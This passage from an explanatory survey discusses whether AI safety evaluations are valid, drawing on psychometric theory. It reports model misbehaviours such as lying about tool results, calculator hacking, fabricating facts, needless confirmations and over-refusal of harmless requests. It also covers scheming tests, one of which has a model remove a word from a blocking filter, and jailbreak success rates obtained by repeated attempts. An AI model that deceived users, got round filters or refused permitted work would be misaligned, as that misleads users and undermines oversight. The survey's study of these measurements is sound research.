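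Campbell and Fiske found that published data often failed these requirements. In a study from 1934, schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty and other traits, and a word-association test measured the same traits. Peer ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74, while the two measures of courtesy correlated only 0.13. The word-association measure of courtesy had a reliability of 0.28, so attenuation could explain part of the gap. But Spearman's correction for attenuation raises the 0.13 only to about 0.27, and the 0.74 to 0.91. The children apparently had a general opinion of each classmate that influenced every rating they gave.

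A test can also be invalid because it correlates too strongly with measures of something else. Three subtests of a "social intelligence" test correlated only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, and they generally correlated more strongly with tests of ordinary mental alertness. Campbell and Fiske saw no evidence of a separate social intelligence in these figures.

What counts as method depends on the tester's purpose. A habit of agreeing with every statement distorts the results of an attitude survey, but a researcher studying acquiescence wants to measure that habit.

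### Internal and external validity

The terms internal and external validity come from research on experiments. Campbell developed them with the psychologist Thomas Cook in their book *Quasi-Experimentation* (1979). Internal validity concerns whether one thing caused a change in another within a study. If a school's scores rise after it adopts a new reading scheme, the pupils may simply have grown older or remembered the test, or the weakest readers may have left. A randomly chosen control group deals with most of these possibilities. External validity concerns whether the causal relation holds for other people, settings and times.

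Cook and Campbell also include construct validity, which they apply to both cause and effect. The school has to ask whether the scheme itself or the extra attention that came with it changed the pupils' reading, and whether the test measured reading or familiarity with its topics. A fourth type, statistical conclusion validity, concerns whether the supposed cause and effect vary together.

Larsen and colleagues describe internal and external validity as adaptations from psychometrics. This blurs a useful distinction between showing that a treatment raised a score and knowing what the score measures. An experiment can show the first beyond reasonable doubt even when nobody knows the second.

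### What the word "valid" describes

By the 1980s, textbooks commonly listed content, criterion and construct validity as separate kinds. Later theorists have disagreed about whether validity is a property of a score's meaning and use, the argument someone builds on the score, or the test itself.

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) says validity concerns the meaning of scores and the actions based on them. Cronbach and Meehl had already written that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". Messick goes further and brings every kind of evidence under construct validity, arguing that a criterion correlation or a review of test content also helps to show what a score means. He does not require any particular kind of evidence. Where contaminated criteria or restricted ranges rule out a criterion study, the tester can rely more on other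 evidence, as long as the evidence as a whole is convincing.

Messick identifies two main threats to validity. A test suffers from construct underrepresentation when it leaves out important parts of the attribute it is meant to measure, and from construct-irrelevant variance when something other than that attribute affects the scores. For example, if a history test is written in difficult prose, poor readers will get scores that understate their knowledge of history. But if the aim is only to predict success in a course that also requires a lot of reading, the difficult prose may improve the prediction.

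More controversially, Messick counts the social consequences of testing as evidence about validity. The main objection is that a single verdict then has to cover several questions. A benchmark might measure refusals accurately and still encourage developers to build models that refuse harmless medical questions, and it is hard to see how one word could convey both facts. Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh complain that, as the concept has broadened, theorists have paid less attention to what it means for a test to be valid than to how to establish that it is or when to use the scores. Messick partly answers the objection by distinguishing harm caused by faulty measurement, which is a problem for the tester, from harm that follows an accurate score, which is a matter of social policy. But his earlier grid, which separated evidence from consequences and interpretation from use, drew the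 opposite criticism. Shepard (2016) lists it as a mistake because it led to false dichotomies between aspects of validity that belong together.

Michael Kane, a measurement theorist, turned this broad view into a procedure in papers from 1992 onwards. The test user writes out the proposed interpretation and use as a chain of steps, then looks for evidence on each step, starting with the weakest. For a refusal score, the chain might run from the model's replies to the marks they receive, then to the refusal rate for all requests of that kind, then to the refusal rate in deployment, and finally to a decision to release the model.

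The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional bodies publish jointly, is close to Kane's position. It ties validity to interpretations and uses, and it replaces the traditional kinds of validity with five sources of evidence: the test's content, the processes by which people respond, the test's internal structure, relations with other variables, and the consequences of testing. Larsen and colleagues used the *Standards* as one starting point for their collection of validity types.

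Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, again treat validity as a property of the test itself. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. A mercury thermometer is valid for measuring temperature because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury. Correlations between the attribute and other things are not part of the definition, and they argue that researchers should instead study how the attribute produces the score.

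From this position, Borsboom and other colleagues argue in *The End of Construct Validity* (2009) against the view that validity is a property of interpretations. They say this view implies that measures of phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought escaped from burning objects, had valid interpretations until chemists refuted the theory. It also implies that the claim "this test measures nothing" could have high construct validity. This is probably the best objection to Kane, who judges an interpretation by its support. Kane's defenders can answer that a judgement about evidence ought to change when the evidence does. That is fair, but it makes "valid" mean "well supported", and people who ask whether a test is valid usually want to know whether it works.

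The strongest objection to the causal definition is that many useful scores don't seem to be caused by a single attribute. Borsboom (2006) distinguishes reflective models, in which a construct causes the scores, from formative models, in which the scores make up the construct. Socioeconomic status is a common example of a formative construct, since a pay rise increases a person's status but isn't caused by an increase in status. If a model's "safety" is likewise a total of refusals, honest answers and obeyed rules, asking what causes the total may be a mistake.

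The definition also needs a threshold, since knowledge of history might slightly affect a score that mostly reflects reading skill. *Rethinking psychological measurement validity* adopts the causal account but requires a causal relation "of sufficient strength". It also distinguishes measurement from prediction, so a score can predict well without being a valid measurement of anything.

### The two vocabularies compared

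The table sets the older terms beside their nearest equivalents in the framework.

| Term | In psychometrics and research on experiments | In the Design Science Validity Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | An outcome outside the test that scores should agree with | A standard that the artifact should match or beat |
| Predictive validity | Agreement with an outcome that comes after the test | Accuracy against results that arose after the data used to create the artifact |
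| Concurrent validity | Agreement with an outcome from about the same time as the test | Performance against outputs from the same period as that data |
| Content validity | The items represent the tasks of interest | No type of this name; theory or model validity comes nearest |
| Internal validity | One thing caused a change in another within a study | Causal validity, for effects of one part of an artifact |
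| External validity | A causal relation holds for other people, settings and times | A criterion or causal claim has support from more than one setting |
| Convergent and discriminant validity | Measures agree when they share a trait, and not merely a method | No equivalent |
| Construct validity | The evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct | No equivalent |

"Criterion" is the term most likely to mislead. In psychometrics, disagreement with the criterion counts against a test. Larsen and colleagues often use the word for the state of the art, and a new artifact may succeed by differing from it, as the aircraft technicians' tool did by being faster than the usual search. The framework also covers artifacts meant to reproduce a standard's outputs, and for those the two meanings are close.

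Whether a study is "predictive" or "concurrent" depends on different dates in psychometrics and in the framework. Suppose a team builds a refusal benchmark in 2024 from that year's user requests. In March 2026, a developer runs it on a model and compares the score with the model's replies to real users from the same week. In psychometrics this is a concurrent study, because the test and outcome coincide. Under the framework it is predictive if the benchmark is the focal artifact, because the replies were produced after the data used to build the benchmark.

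The term "causal validity" is also ambiguous. A paper that uses it could be referring to Cook and Campbell's question of whether a treatment changed an outcome, the framework's question of whether one part of an artifact did, or the definition of validity proposed by Borsboom and colleagues, in which the attribute causes the score.

The framework has no branch for construct validity. Larsen and colleagues published a list of the older validity names they placed in the framework, and it omits construct, content, convergent and discriminant validity. Some of the experienced design scientists they consulted still described their own projects in psychometric terms, including "construct validity".

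The framework has no type for construct validity, and its existing types cover only part of it. Theory validity would cover a comparison between a benchmark's items and a theory of refusal. Concurrent validity would cover a comparison with an established benchmark if the researcher could defend that benchmark as a standard, but Cronbach and Meehl introduced constructs for cases in which no standard is good enough. Discriminant evidence fits concurrent validity even less well, because it requires low agreement with a measure of something else, which wouldn't count as a standard.

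### The refusal example with the model as the focal artifact

The fictional developer's new chat model refused 980 of 1,000 harmful requests. Suppose its previous model refused 940 of the same requests, and the developer claims the new one is safer. In the framework, the new model is the focal artifact, the old model is the reference entity, and the comparison supports a criterion claim. The difference of 40 requests is far too large to be explained by chance.

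A psychometrician would first ask what the marks measure. Suppose the grader only searches for the words "I can't help with that". The old model always stops after that phrase. The new model has learned to open with it, but in 60 of its 980 apparent refusals it goes on to give the help. It therefore refused only 920 requests, fewer than the old model. The comparison leads to the wrong conclusion even though it follows the framework's pattern.

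This is construct-irrelevant variance in Messick's sense, because a habit of phrasing affects a score that should reflect refusals. It also affects the two models unequally. The online textbook chapter *Constructs and Latent Variables in Psychometrics* warns that a difference between groups' scores may come from the attribute, from how the test works in each group, or from both. This warning applies to models from different developers, which have different habits of phrasing.

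The causal claim runs into a similar problem. Suppose a version without safety training refuses only 300 of the requests under otherwise identical conditions. The study then has good internal validity, and the training did raise the score, but it may have done so partly by teaching the model the phrase. Cronbach and Meehl describe a human counterpart in coaching before an exam. If coaching improves pupils' test results but not their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability.

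### The refusal example with the benchmark as the focal artifact

The two vocabularies almost coincide for the claim "this benchmark predicts how often a model refuses harmful requests from real users". The refusal rate in deployment is an outside outcome, as psychometrics requires, and it can also serve as the framework's standard. Psychometrics offers much more guidance on how to study the relation between benchmark scores and that rate.

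A researcher might compare benchmark scores with deployed refusal rates for ten models, reviewing 500 harmful requests to each. At a refusal rate of about 90%, each measured rate has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points from sampling alone. If the models' true rates also have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, half the observed variance is error, so the reliability of the outcome is 0.5. With a benchmark reliability of 0.9, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as about 0.54. With only ten models, the 95% interval around 0.54 runs from about −0.14 to 0.87, so the researcher could hardly tell a good benchmark from a useless one.

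Restriction of range worsens the problem if developers release only models that score above, say, 95%. The researcher then has no data on how the low-scoring models behave in deployment, just as the university has no grades for the applicants it turned away. Contamination could make the benchmark look better than it is. If the same automated judge marks both the benchmark and the real conversations, and mistakes the same phrases for refusals in both, its errors will raise the correlation. Campbell and Fiske would regard this as a shared method, and the remedy is to use a more independent method, such as human reviewers who have not seen the scores.

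Discriminant evidence would come from testing the models on harmless requests. If the models that refuse harmful requests most often also refuse harmless ones most often, the benchmark may measure a general reluctance to answer. The score could still predict refusals of harmful requests well, so a criterion study might not reveal the problem. A buyer who took the score as a sign of good judgement about harm would then be mistaken.

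A causal claim about the benchmark, in the framework's sense, would be about one of its parts. A researcher could test such a claim by removing all items that disguise a harmful request as fiction and checking whether the scores then predict deployed behaviour less well. The condition set by Borsboom and colleagues requires a different experiment, in which the researcher changes how strongly a model tends to refuse and checks whether the score changes too. The researcher could do this by comparing versions of the model with and without safety training, but would need independent evidence, perhaps from people reading the replies closely, that the training changed the tendency to refuse and not merely the wording.

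### Why the framework goes beyond psychometrics, and the reply

Larsen and colleagues say that psychometrics focuses strongly on measurement and that its validity types are "insufficient to support the range of knowledge claims" in a design science project. One of their examples is a shower meter that displays water and energy use, whose designers claimed that the display lowered energy consumption compared with showers without one. The meter's value depends on how it affects a household's energy use. The designers could not have learned from a list of ways to validate questionnaires which comparison to make, or that a claim about the display differs from a claim about the whole device.

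The argument is sound within its scope. Most artifacts are not tests, and even for tests, psychometrics has no standard vocabulary for crediting a result to one component. Like the claim about the shower meter, most claims about AI models in system cards are that a product performs well or that one of its safeguards works.

Psychometricians reply that a comparison of scores means little until people know what the scores measure. Messick applies this point beyond questionnaires and people. He uses "score" for any summary of consistent behaviour or performance, including attributes of groups, situations, institutions and objects. By that definition, a language model's refusal rate and a shower's energy consumption are both scores.

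How much the reply matters depends on the outcome being measured. Engineers agree on what a kilowatt-hour is and have instruments that measure it accurately, so the designers of the shower meter could take the measurement for granted. The same was nearly true of the time technicians spent searching a manual. A refusal is harder to measure because somebody has to decide which requests are harmful and whether a partial answer counts as help. Constructs such as honesty or a tendency to deceive are harder still, so a developer who claims that one model does better than another on them needs separate evidence that the test measures them at all.

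## Predictive and concurrent validity: do scores agree with deployed behaviour?

The most direct way to check a safety evaluation is to compare its results with how models later behave in deployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives reasons to expect a poor match. It concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour, and describes error-prone models that scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones.

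### What a prediction has to specify

The claim "This benchmark predicts deployed behaviour" is too vague to test until someone specifies an outcome, such as the share of replies that reviewers mark as harassment, and the population of uses in which to measure it. They must also specify the period, because a model's behaviour can change while it is in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour in ChatGPT varied more during one model's time in use than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this.

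A prediction also needs an error measure. Chan points out that underestimating a model's dangers may harm society more than overestimating them, but a regulator who punished only underestimates would encourage developers to forecast high every time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) lists false alarms and wasted auditing effort as consequences of overestimation.

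An evaluation's predictions should be more accurate than a baseline. Chan suggests comparing forecasters with people who know only basic facts about a model, such as its size. For a new version of an existing product, an even simpler baseline is to predict that nothing will change. An evaluation that can't beat this forecast adds little as a predictor, though it may still be useful for other purposes.

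Different users also need different predictions. A buyer choosing between models needs only their rank, and Yu and colleagues consider benchmark failure rates useful mainly for ranking. A developer replacing a model wants to know whether the new one will misbehave more or less often, and anyone estimating how many people a model will harm needs a rate. A forecast can get one of these right and another wrong. If the old model misbehaved in 10 of every 100,000 replies, and the new one is forecast to misbehave in 30 but does so in 12, the forecast correctly predicts an increase but is 2.5 times the actual rate. If the forecast is instead 11 and the result is 9, the forecast gets the direction wrong but is close to the actual rate.

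### OpenAI's forecasting experiment

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to forecast how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would misbehave in ChatGPT. They drew a random sample of users' de-identified conversations with an earlier model, GPT-5.2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. An automated audit then searched the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and graders built on GPT-5 Thinking checked each reply for 20 known kinds. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly kinds of deception, such as lying about a tool's results.

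The forecast for each category was the share of replies that the graders flagged. After release, the same graders assessed about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations from the second and third weeks of use. The team also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models in the series. All the data came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. The team excluded business accounts, the API, the coding product Codex and conversations with file attachments, so the results do not cover those uses.

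The team compared its method, deployment simulation, with two baselines. The first was the previous model's failure rate in ordinary use. The second was Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made up of real user prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. This test covers only nine of the 20 categories, and its raw failure rates are far higher than those in ordinary use. To turn them into forecasts, the team fitted a line for each category relating three earlier models' test scores to their failure rates in use. Three points are few for fitting a line, so this is a weak baseline for rates. It predicted 0.7 cases of help with non-violent wrongdoing per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 11.4.

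Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses. They expected simulation to forecast rates better than the previous model's rates did, and better than Challenging Prompts did. They also expected no new kind of misaligned behaviour to appear in more than about 0.003% of replies. For the first two hypotheses, they scored each forecast with a standard measure of how improbable it made the observed count:

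loss = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of replies in the sample and K is the number the graders flagged. A lower loss is better. For rare behaviours, the penalty for being wrong by a given factor grows in proportion to the actual rate. A twofold error about something that happens 300 times in 100,000 replies counts 100 times as much as a twofold error about something that happens three times. The formula also penalises a forecast of double the true rate about 1.6 times as heavily as a forecast of half the true rate, the opposite of the priority Chan suggests.

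### What the forecasts got right and wrong

Simulation did best at predicting the direction of change. Of the cases that both methods covered, 13 changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these (92%), and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes that large.

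Simulation did less well at forecasting rates. Its forecasts beat the previous model's rates in 11 of 20 categories, but their average loss was slightly higher, so the result did not support the first hypothesis (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, simulation would do at least this well about two times in three. The table gives some of the category rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
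|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation very accurately predicted a threefold increase in lying about tools, which a developer who assumed no change would have missed. But it also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, when they became more common. Because the loss gives most weight to common behaviours, these two results almost cancel out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

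In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. The actual rate of this behaviour was 21 times the forecast, whereas using the previous model's rate as the forecast would have given a figure about three times too low. Williams and colleagues attribute their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which better engineering might remove. They also say that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

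Simulation beat Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories, with p = 0.047 for the second hypothesis. The audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, as the third hypothesis predicted. This conclusion assumes that the audit would detect any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample. The only evidence for this assumption is one retrospective case, in which the audit found calculator hacking in simulated conversations with GPT-5.1, where the behaviour was fairly common.

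### How well the results stand up

OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), compares simulation with the baselines only for changes by a factor of at least 1.5, on the grounds that large changes matter most for release decisions. That is reasonable, but nobody knows before release which behaviours will change that much. Restricting the comparison this way also means that a forecast of no change is always wrong by a factor of at least 1.5. Of the 14 smaller changes, simulation correctly predicted the direction of eight and Challenging Prompts nine.

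The gap between simulation (92%) and Challenging Prompts (54%) on large changes depends heavily on extremism, which accounted for three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts. No model had produced an unsafe reply to the test's extremism prompts, so the test predicted no direction of change, and the study counted each tie as an error. That is fair, since a developer could have learned nothing about extremism from the saturated test. Without extremism, though, simulation would score nine out of ten and Challenging Prompts seven out of ten.

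The timing of the forecasts also matters. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. They first looked at the outcomes the next day. They then found two mistakes in the registered baselines and corrected them, which made their own method look worse in both cases. The p-values changed at each stage:

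| Forecasts | Simulation against previous rates | Simulation against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Updated after release, before the team saw outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after the team saw outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Only the first set of forecasts meets Larsen and colleagues' condition for the strongest predictive evidence, that forecasts be registered before the results exist, and it gave no clear support for either hypothesis. The April forecasts are weaker evidence because the model was already in public use while the team revised its method. Nobody had seen the measurements, but news of the model's behaviour could have influenced the revisions. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the final result against Challenging Prompts is not confirmatory.

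The study's best-looking number is a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of category and model. Much of this correlation arises because some misbehaviours are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content, and any forecast that put the common behaviours above the rare ones would correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published category rates give a correlation with the actual rates of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for simply reusing the previous model's rates. Predicting changes in the rates is a harder test. Forecast and actual changes have a correlation of about 0.4 on the same scale, or about 0.7 when calculator hacking is excluded. The simulation seems to contain real information about change, but a single bad error can hide much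 of it.

Another weakness is that the same graders marked both the forecasts and the outcomes. If they noticed only half of all fabricated facts, a model that fabricated facts 600 times in 100,000 replies would have a forecast and a measured outcome of about 300 each. The forecast would look perfect, although both numbers would be half the true rate. OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier system cards, and using one grader throughout is sensible if the aim is to isolate the effect of the simulation. But the experiment supports only the claim that the rate graders flag in simulation predicts the rate they flag in deployment.

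OpenAI already uses the method in system cards. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates that about 0.056% of the model's replies would potentially violate the harassment policy if no other safeguards were in place, and warns that such estimates sometimes have "significant biases". The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a relative claim instead. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misalignment as its predecessor. A relative claim is easier to support if the errors affect both models about equally.

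### Do early-warning tests give early warning?

Some evaluations are meant to predict dangers that have not yet appeared, such as scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers or users. In May 2024, the evaluation company Apollo Research built "precursor" tests for abilities that scheming seemed to require. In one, a model must write an email containing a certain word, detect that a filter is blocking it and remove the word from the filter's list. In December 2024, the company published tests of scheming itself, in which a model finds that its goal conflicts with its developers' wishes.

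Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) compares 22 models' scores on precursor tests with their scores on scheming tests, using 100 runs of each task. The precursor tests had low to medium predictive power. The easy versions, which gave models hints, were somewhat useful, but the hard versions were useless or misleading. Apollo Research also looked for a pair of thresholds that could serve as a warning, so that no model below the first on the precursor tests would exceed the second on the scheming tests. Some pairs rarely missed a model, but these were often almost trivially true, such as one that counted only scheming scores above 0.85. The company judged the miss rates unacceptable for high-risk decisions.

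The hard precursor tasks were part of the problem because they often depended on a single unusual insight. Even very capable models rarely check whether something is altering their own output, so many scored zero and the tasks could not distinguish between them. The precursor scores also correlated 0.82 with an index of general ability. That index correlated 0.41 with the scheming scores, although the result was not statistically significant with so few models. This suggests using general ability as a baseline in future studies of this kind, since a precursor test that predicts scheming no better than general ability does gives no additional warning of it.

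The study's criterion was another evaluation rather than deployed behaviour, so even a strong relation would not have shown that the precursor tests predicted scheming in deployment. Apollo Research acknowledges that the scheming evaluation mixed the ability to scheme with the inclination to do so, which may partly explain the weak relation. The study also did not fully test early warning, because it compared precursor and scheming scores from the same models. An early-warning claim would require precursor scores to rise in one generation of models before scheming scores rose in a later one.

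### When two tests agree

A concurrent claim is that a test agrees with an outcome from about the same time. Sheahan and Carroll, two of the researchers behind OpenAI's forecasting experiment, investigated whether outsiders could use public conversations in place of OpenAI's private ones. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), they ranked five OpenAI models by how often each misbehaved when continuing the public conversations, and again by how often it did so in real use. The average Spearman correlation over 18 kinds of misbehaviour was 0.57. (A Spearman correlation compares rankings and is 1 when the order is identical.)

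Sheahan and Carroll found much closer agreement between two tests. They asked a judge model to flag any misaligned behaviour in public conversations with models from several companies, and compared the resulting ranking with published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that places models in invented high-stakes scenarios. For the 11 models with both scores, the correlation was 0.97. This is surprising because the public conversations were mostly short and ordinary. They suggest that everyday misbehaviour may be a good sign of how a model acts when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday faults such as making things up. In the second case, the two tests could agree almost perfectly while neither measured high-stakes behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is right, and the two rankings alone are not enough to tell.

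### Comparing attack success rates

Developers also test models with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. These tests usually produce an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the model to comply. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) gives two conditions that together justify treating a model with a lower rate as safer. The rates must be estimates of comparable quantities, and the measurements must be accurate enough to estimate them.

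Published studies often fail the first condition because they count success differently. One study reported that its new attack succeeded on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for an older attack. For each request, however, the older attack produced a single final reply, while the new one produced 392 replies under various settings and used the most promising. If a model complies with a request with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

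1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, the chance of at least one success is 98%, so an attack that rarely works can still succeed almost every time if it is repeated enough. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to a version of Llama 2 up to 50 times each. The model complied at least once with 83% of them, close to the 88% that another study had reported for the best of 17 jailbreaks, although the two studies used different judges. Repeated attempts also complicate comparisons between models, because a model that resists one attempt per request is not necessarily safer than one that complies once in 392 attempts.

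The second condition can fail even when two studies count in the same way. Let α be the true attack success rate. Let the true positive rate (TPR) be the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) be the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. The expected measured rate is then:

expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two equally safe models, each with a true rate of 0.5, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured rate is still 0.46 for one model and 0.60 for the other. These figures follow if the judge's true and false positive rates are 0.76 and 0.16 for the first model, but 0.90 and 0.30 for the second. Equal accuracy does not make the measured rates comparable, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes about the two models.

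Something similar may have happened in OpenAI's own tests. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on a set of difficult prompts about hate, compared with 0.943 for its predecessor. OpenAI traced the lower score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates for each model can solve the equation for the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

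After the correction, both models in the example score 0.5. To estimate the error rates, people must check a sample of replies from every model, and Chouldechova and colleagues note that jailbreak studies rarely report a judge's accuracy for each model separately. The correction also assumes that people agree on what counts as a success.

### Ranking agents by how well their scores carry over

In *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), Patel and colleagues propose building a check on predictive validity into leaderboards. They examine a contest in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. Teams could see their scores on public tasks, and the organisers later scored the agents on hidden ones. On the planning track, the public and hidden rankings of 20 teams had a Spearman correlation of 0.69. On the execution track, the correlation for 13 teams was −0.13, with a 95% interval from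 about −0.64 to 0.45. That interval is compatible with no relation or a moderate one, and Patel and colleagues treat the execution result as only suggestive.

One proposal is for leaderboards to test how well rankings carry over to withheld tasks, other types of equipment and reworded versions of the same tasks. Each agent's score would be its average performance minus penalties for unstable rank across these tests and for uneven results from task to task. The weights have not yet been fixed, and the score has not been tested to see whether it works.

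The tests of stability are a good idea, but the proposed score treats a property of the whole leaderboard as a property of each agent. Predictive validity is defined in the proposal as the correlation between rankings on familiar and new tasks, which can't be calculated for a single agent. The formula rewards agents whose results are high and steady. Buyers may well want such agents, but they would score well even on a poor leaderboard. The hidden tasks are also a test, so even a perfect correlation with them would not show how the agents perform in a real plant.

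### What zero failures can rule out

A model that passes every item on a test may still fail many times in use, and a simple calculation shows how many failures a clean result leaves possible. If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

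The approximation is known as the rule of three. For 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.3%. If the true rate were any higher, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. The true number of failures in 10 million uses may be zero, but the test can't rule out a rate of 0.3%, which would mean 30,000.

Doctors face the same problem when a small trial has not yet shown any complications. According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), medical researchers have long recommended reporting an upper bound on the risk, because seeing no complications does not mean the risk is zero.

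A larger sample lowers the failure rate that can be ruled out only in proportion to its size. Showing that a failure happens less than once in 10 million uses takes about 30 million clean trials. OpenAI says its simulations cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages. The limit was higher for new kinds of misbehaviour, because the team allowed for up to ten new types and relied on the audit only for those that appeared at least ten times. Even 700,000 clean replies could therefore rule out only rates above about 0.003%, and a behaviour just below that limit could occur nearly 290 times in 10 million replies.

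The calculation also depends on the trials being independent and resembling real use. If 1,000 prompts are 50 requests in 20 wordings each, and the model treats all the wordings of a request alike, the test contains only 50 independent trials and the bound rises to about 6%. It also matters whether a trial is a single step or a whole task. An agent with a 0.3% chance of failure at each step has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in a 100-step task, if the steps are independent. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) adds that turning a clean record into a limit on an agent's overall risk requires a model of the harm its failures cause.

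Clean results still provide some evidence about failure rates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should favour one possible failure rate over another twice as high. For rates of 0.5% and 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. For rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, it multiplies them by only 1.3. A benchmark of ordinary size can therefore provide strong evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones.

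Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimate rare failure rates without enormous samples. They make a model fail more often by partly reversing the effect of its safety training, measure the higher rate with fewer samples, and extrapolate back to the original model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of rates they measured directly. The method estimated rates as low as about one in 100,000 from up to roughly 1,000 labelled replies, plus a low-effort scan of unlabelled ones, where direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands. It needs access to the probabilities the model assigns to each word before and after safety training, which outside evaluators usually lack for commercial models. The estimates also apply only to the kinds of prompt they sampled.

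## Characteristic validity: judging an evaluation by its content and design

Evaluators cannot compare a new safety benchmark with deployment outcomes that have not yet occurred, and some harms, such as an engineered epidemic, may never occur. They can still examine the benchmark's definition of harm, the requests it contains, how its builders chose them, the scoring rule and the steps that keep test items out of training data. Larsen and colleagues use "characteristic validity" to mean comparing such features of a focal artifact, here the benchmark, with a standard.

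Inspection alone can expose serious faults. R-Judge is a benchmark in which models label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of four agent-safety benchmarks, reports that a rule of always answering "unsafe" outscored five of the models on R-Judge. The audit warns against relying on the F1 score alone, and the formula shows why:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

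TP is the number of unsafe records that a model flags, FP the number of safe records it flags, and FN the number of unsafe records it misses. Safe records that the model passes do not appear in the formula. Suppose that 50 of 100 records are unsafe. A model that always answers "unsafe" classifies 50 records correctly and has an F1 of 0.67. A model that flags 25 of the unsafe records and five of the safe ones classifies 70 correctly, but its F1 is 0.63. Anyone could work this out from the scoring rule before a model is in use.

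### An existing test or a theory as the standard

A benchmark's instance validity rests on a comparison with another benchmark. AIR 2024 takes its risk categories from eight government regulations and 16 company policies, and its developers checked three earlier safety benchmarks against this list. Yu and colleagues report that the most comprehensive of the three covered only 71% of the categories at the list's third level. Its gaps included automated decision-making and discrimination against protected groups. This supports the claim that AIR 2024 covers more kinds of regulated harm than its predecessors, although the comparison favours AIR 2024 because its developers drew up the list.

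A safety benchmark may have broader coverage than any other and still be inadequate. When Yu and colleagues assessed AIR 2024 with their own 37-item checklist for safety benchmarks, it fully met 7 items, partly met 15 and missed 15. For example, it tests models only in single exchanges and reports refusal rates without confidence intervals.

Theory validity is how well an evaluation fits an account of how harm comes about. Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark of how chat models respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. They limited it to this group because developmental psychopathology, the study of how mental disorders develop over a lifetime, treats adolescence as a distinct period that depends on local circumstances. In the scenarios, teenagers disclose a problem directly, hint at it, present it as role-play or reveal it over several messages. The benchmark weights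 cases by severity, using an established assessment of children's needs. Experts converted the assessment's four levels to weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so one case at the top level counts as much as ten at the second-lowest. The criteria for a good reply come from a scale for rating therapists' competence.

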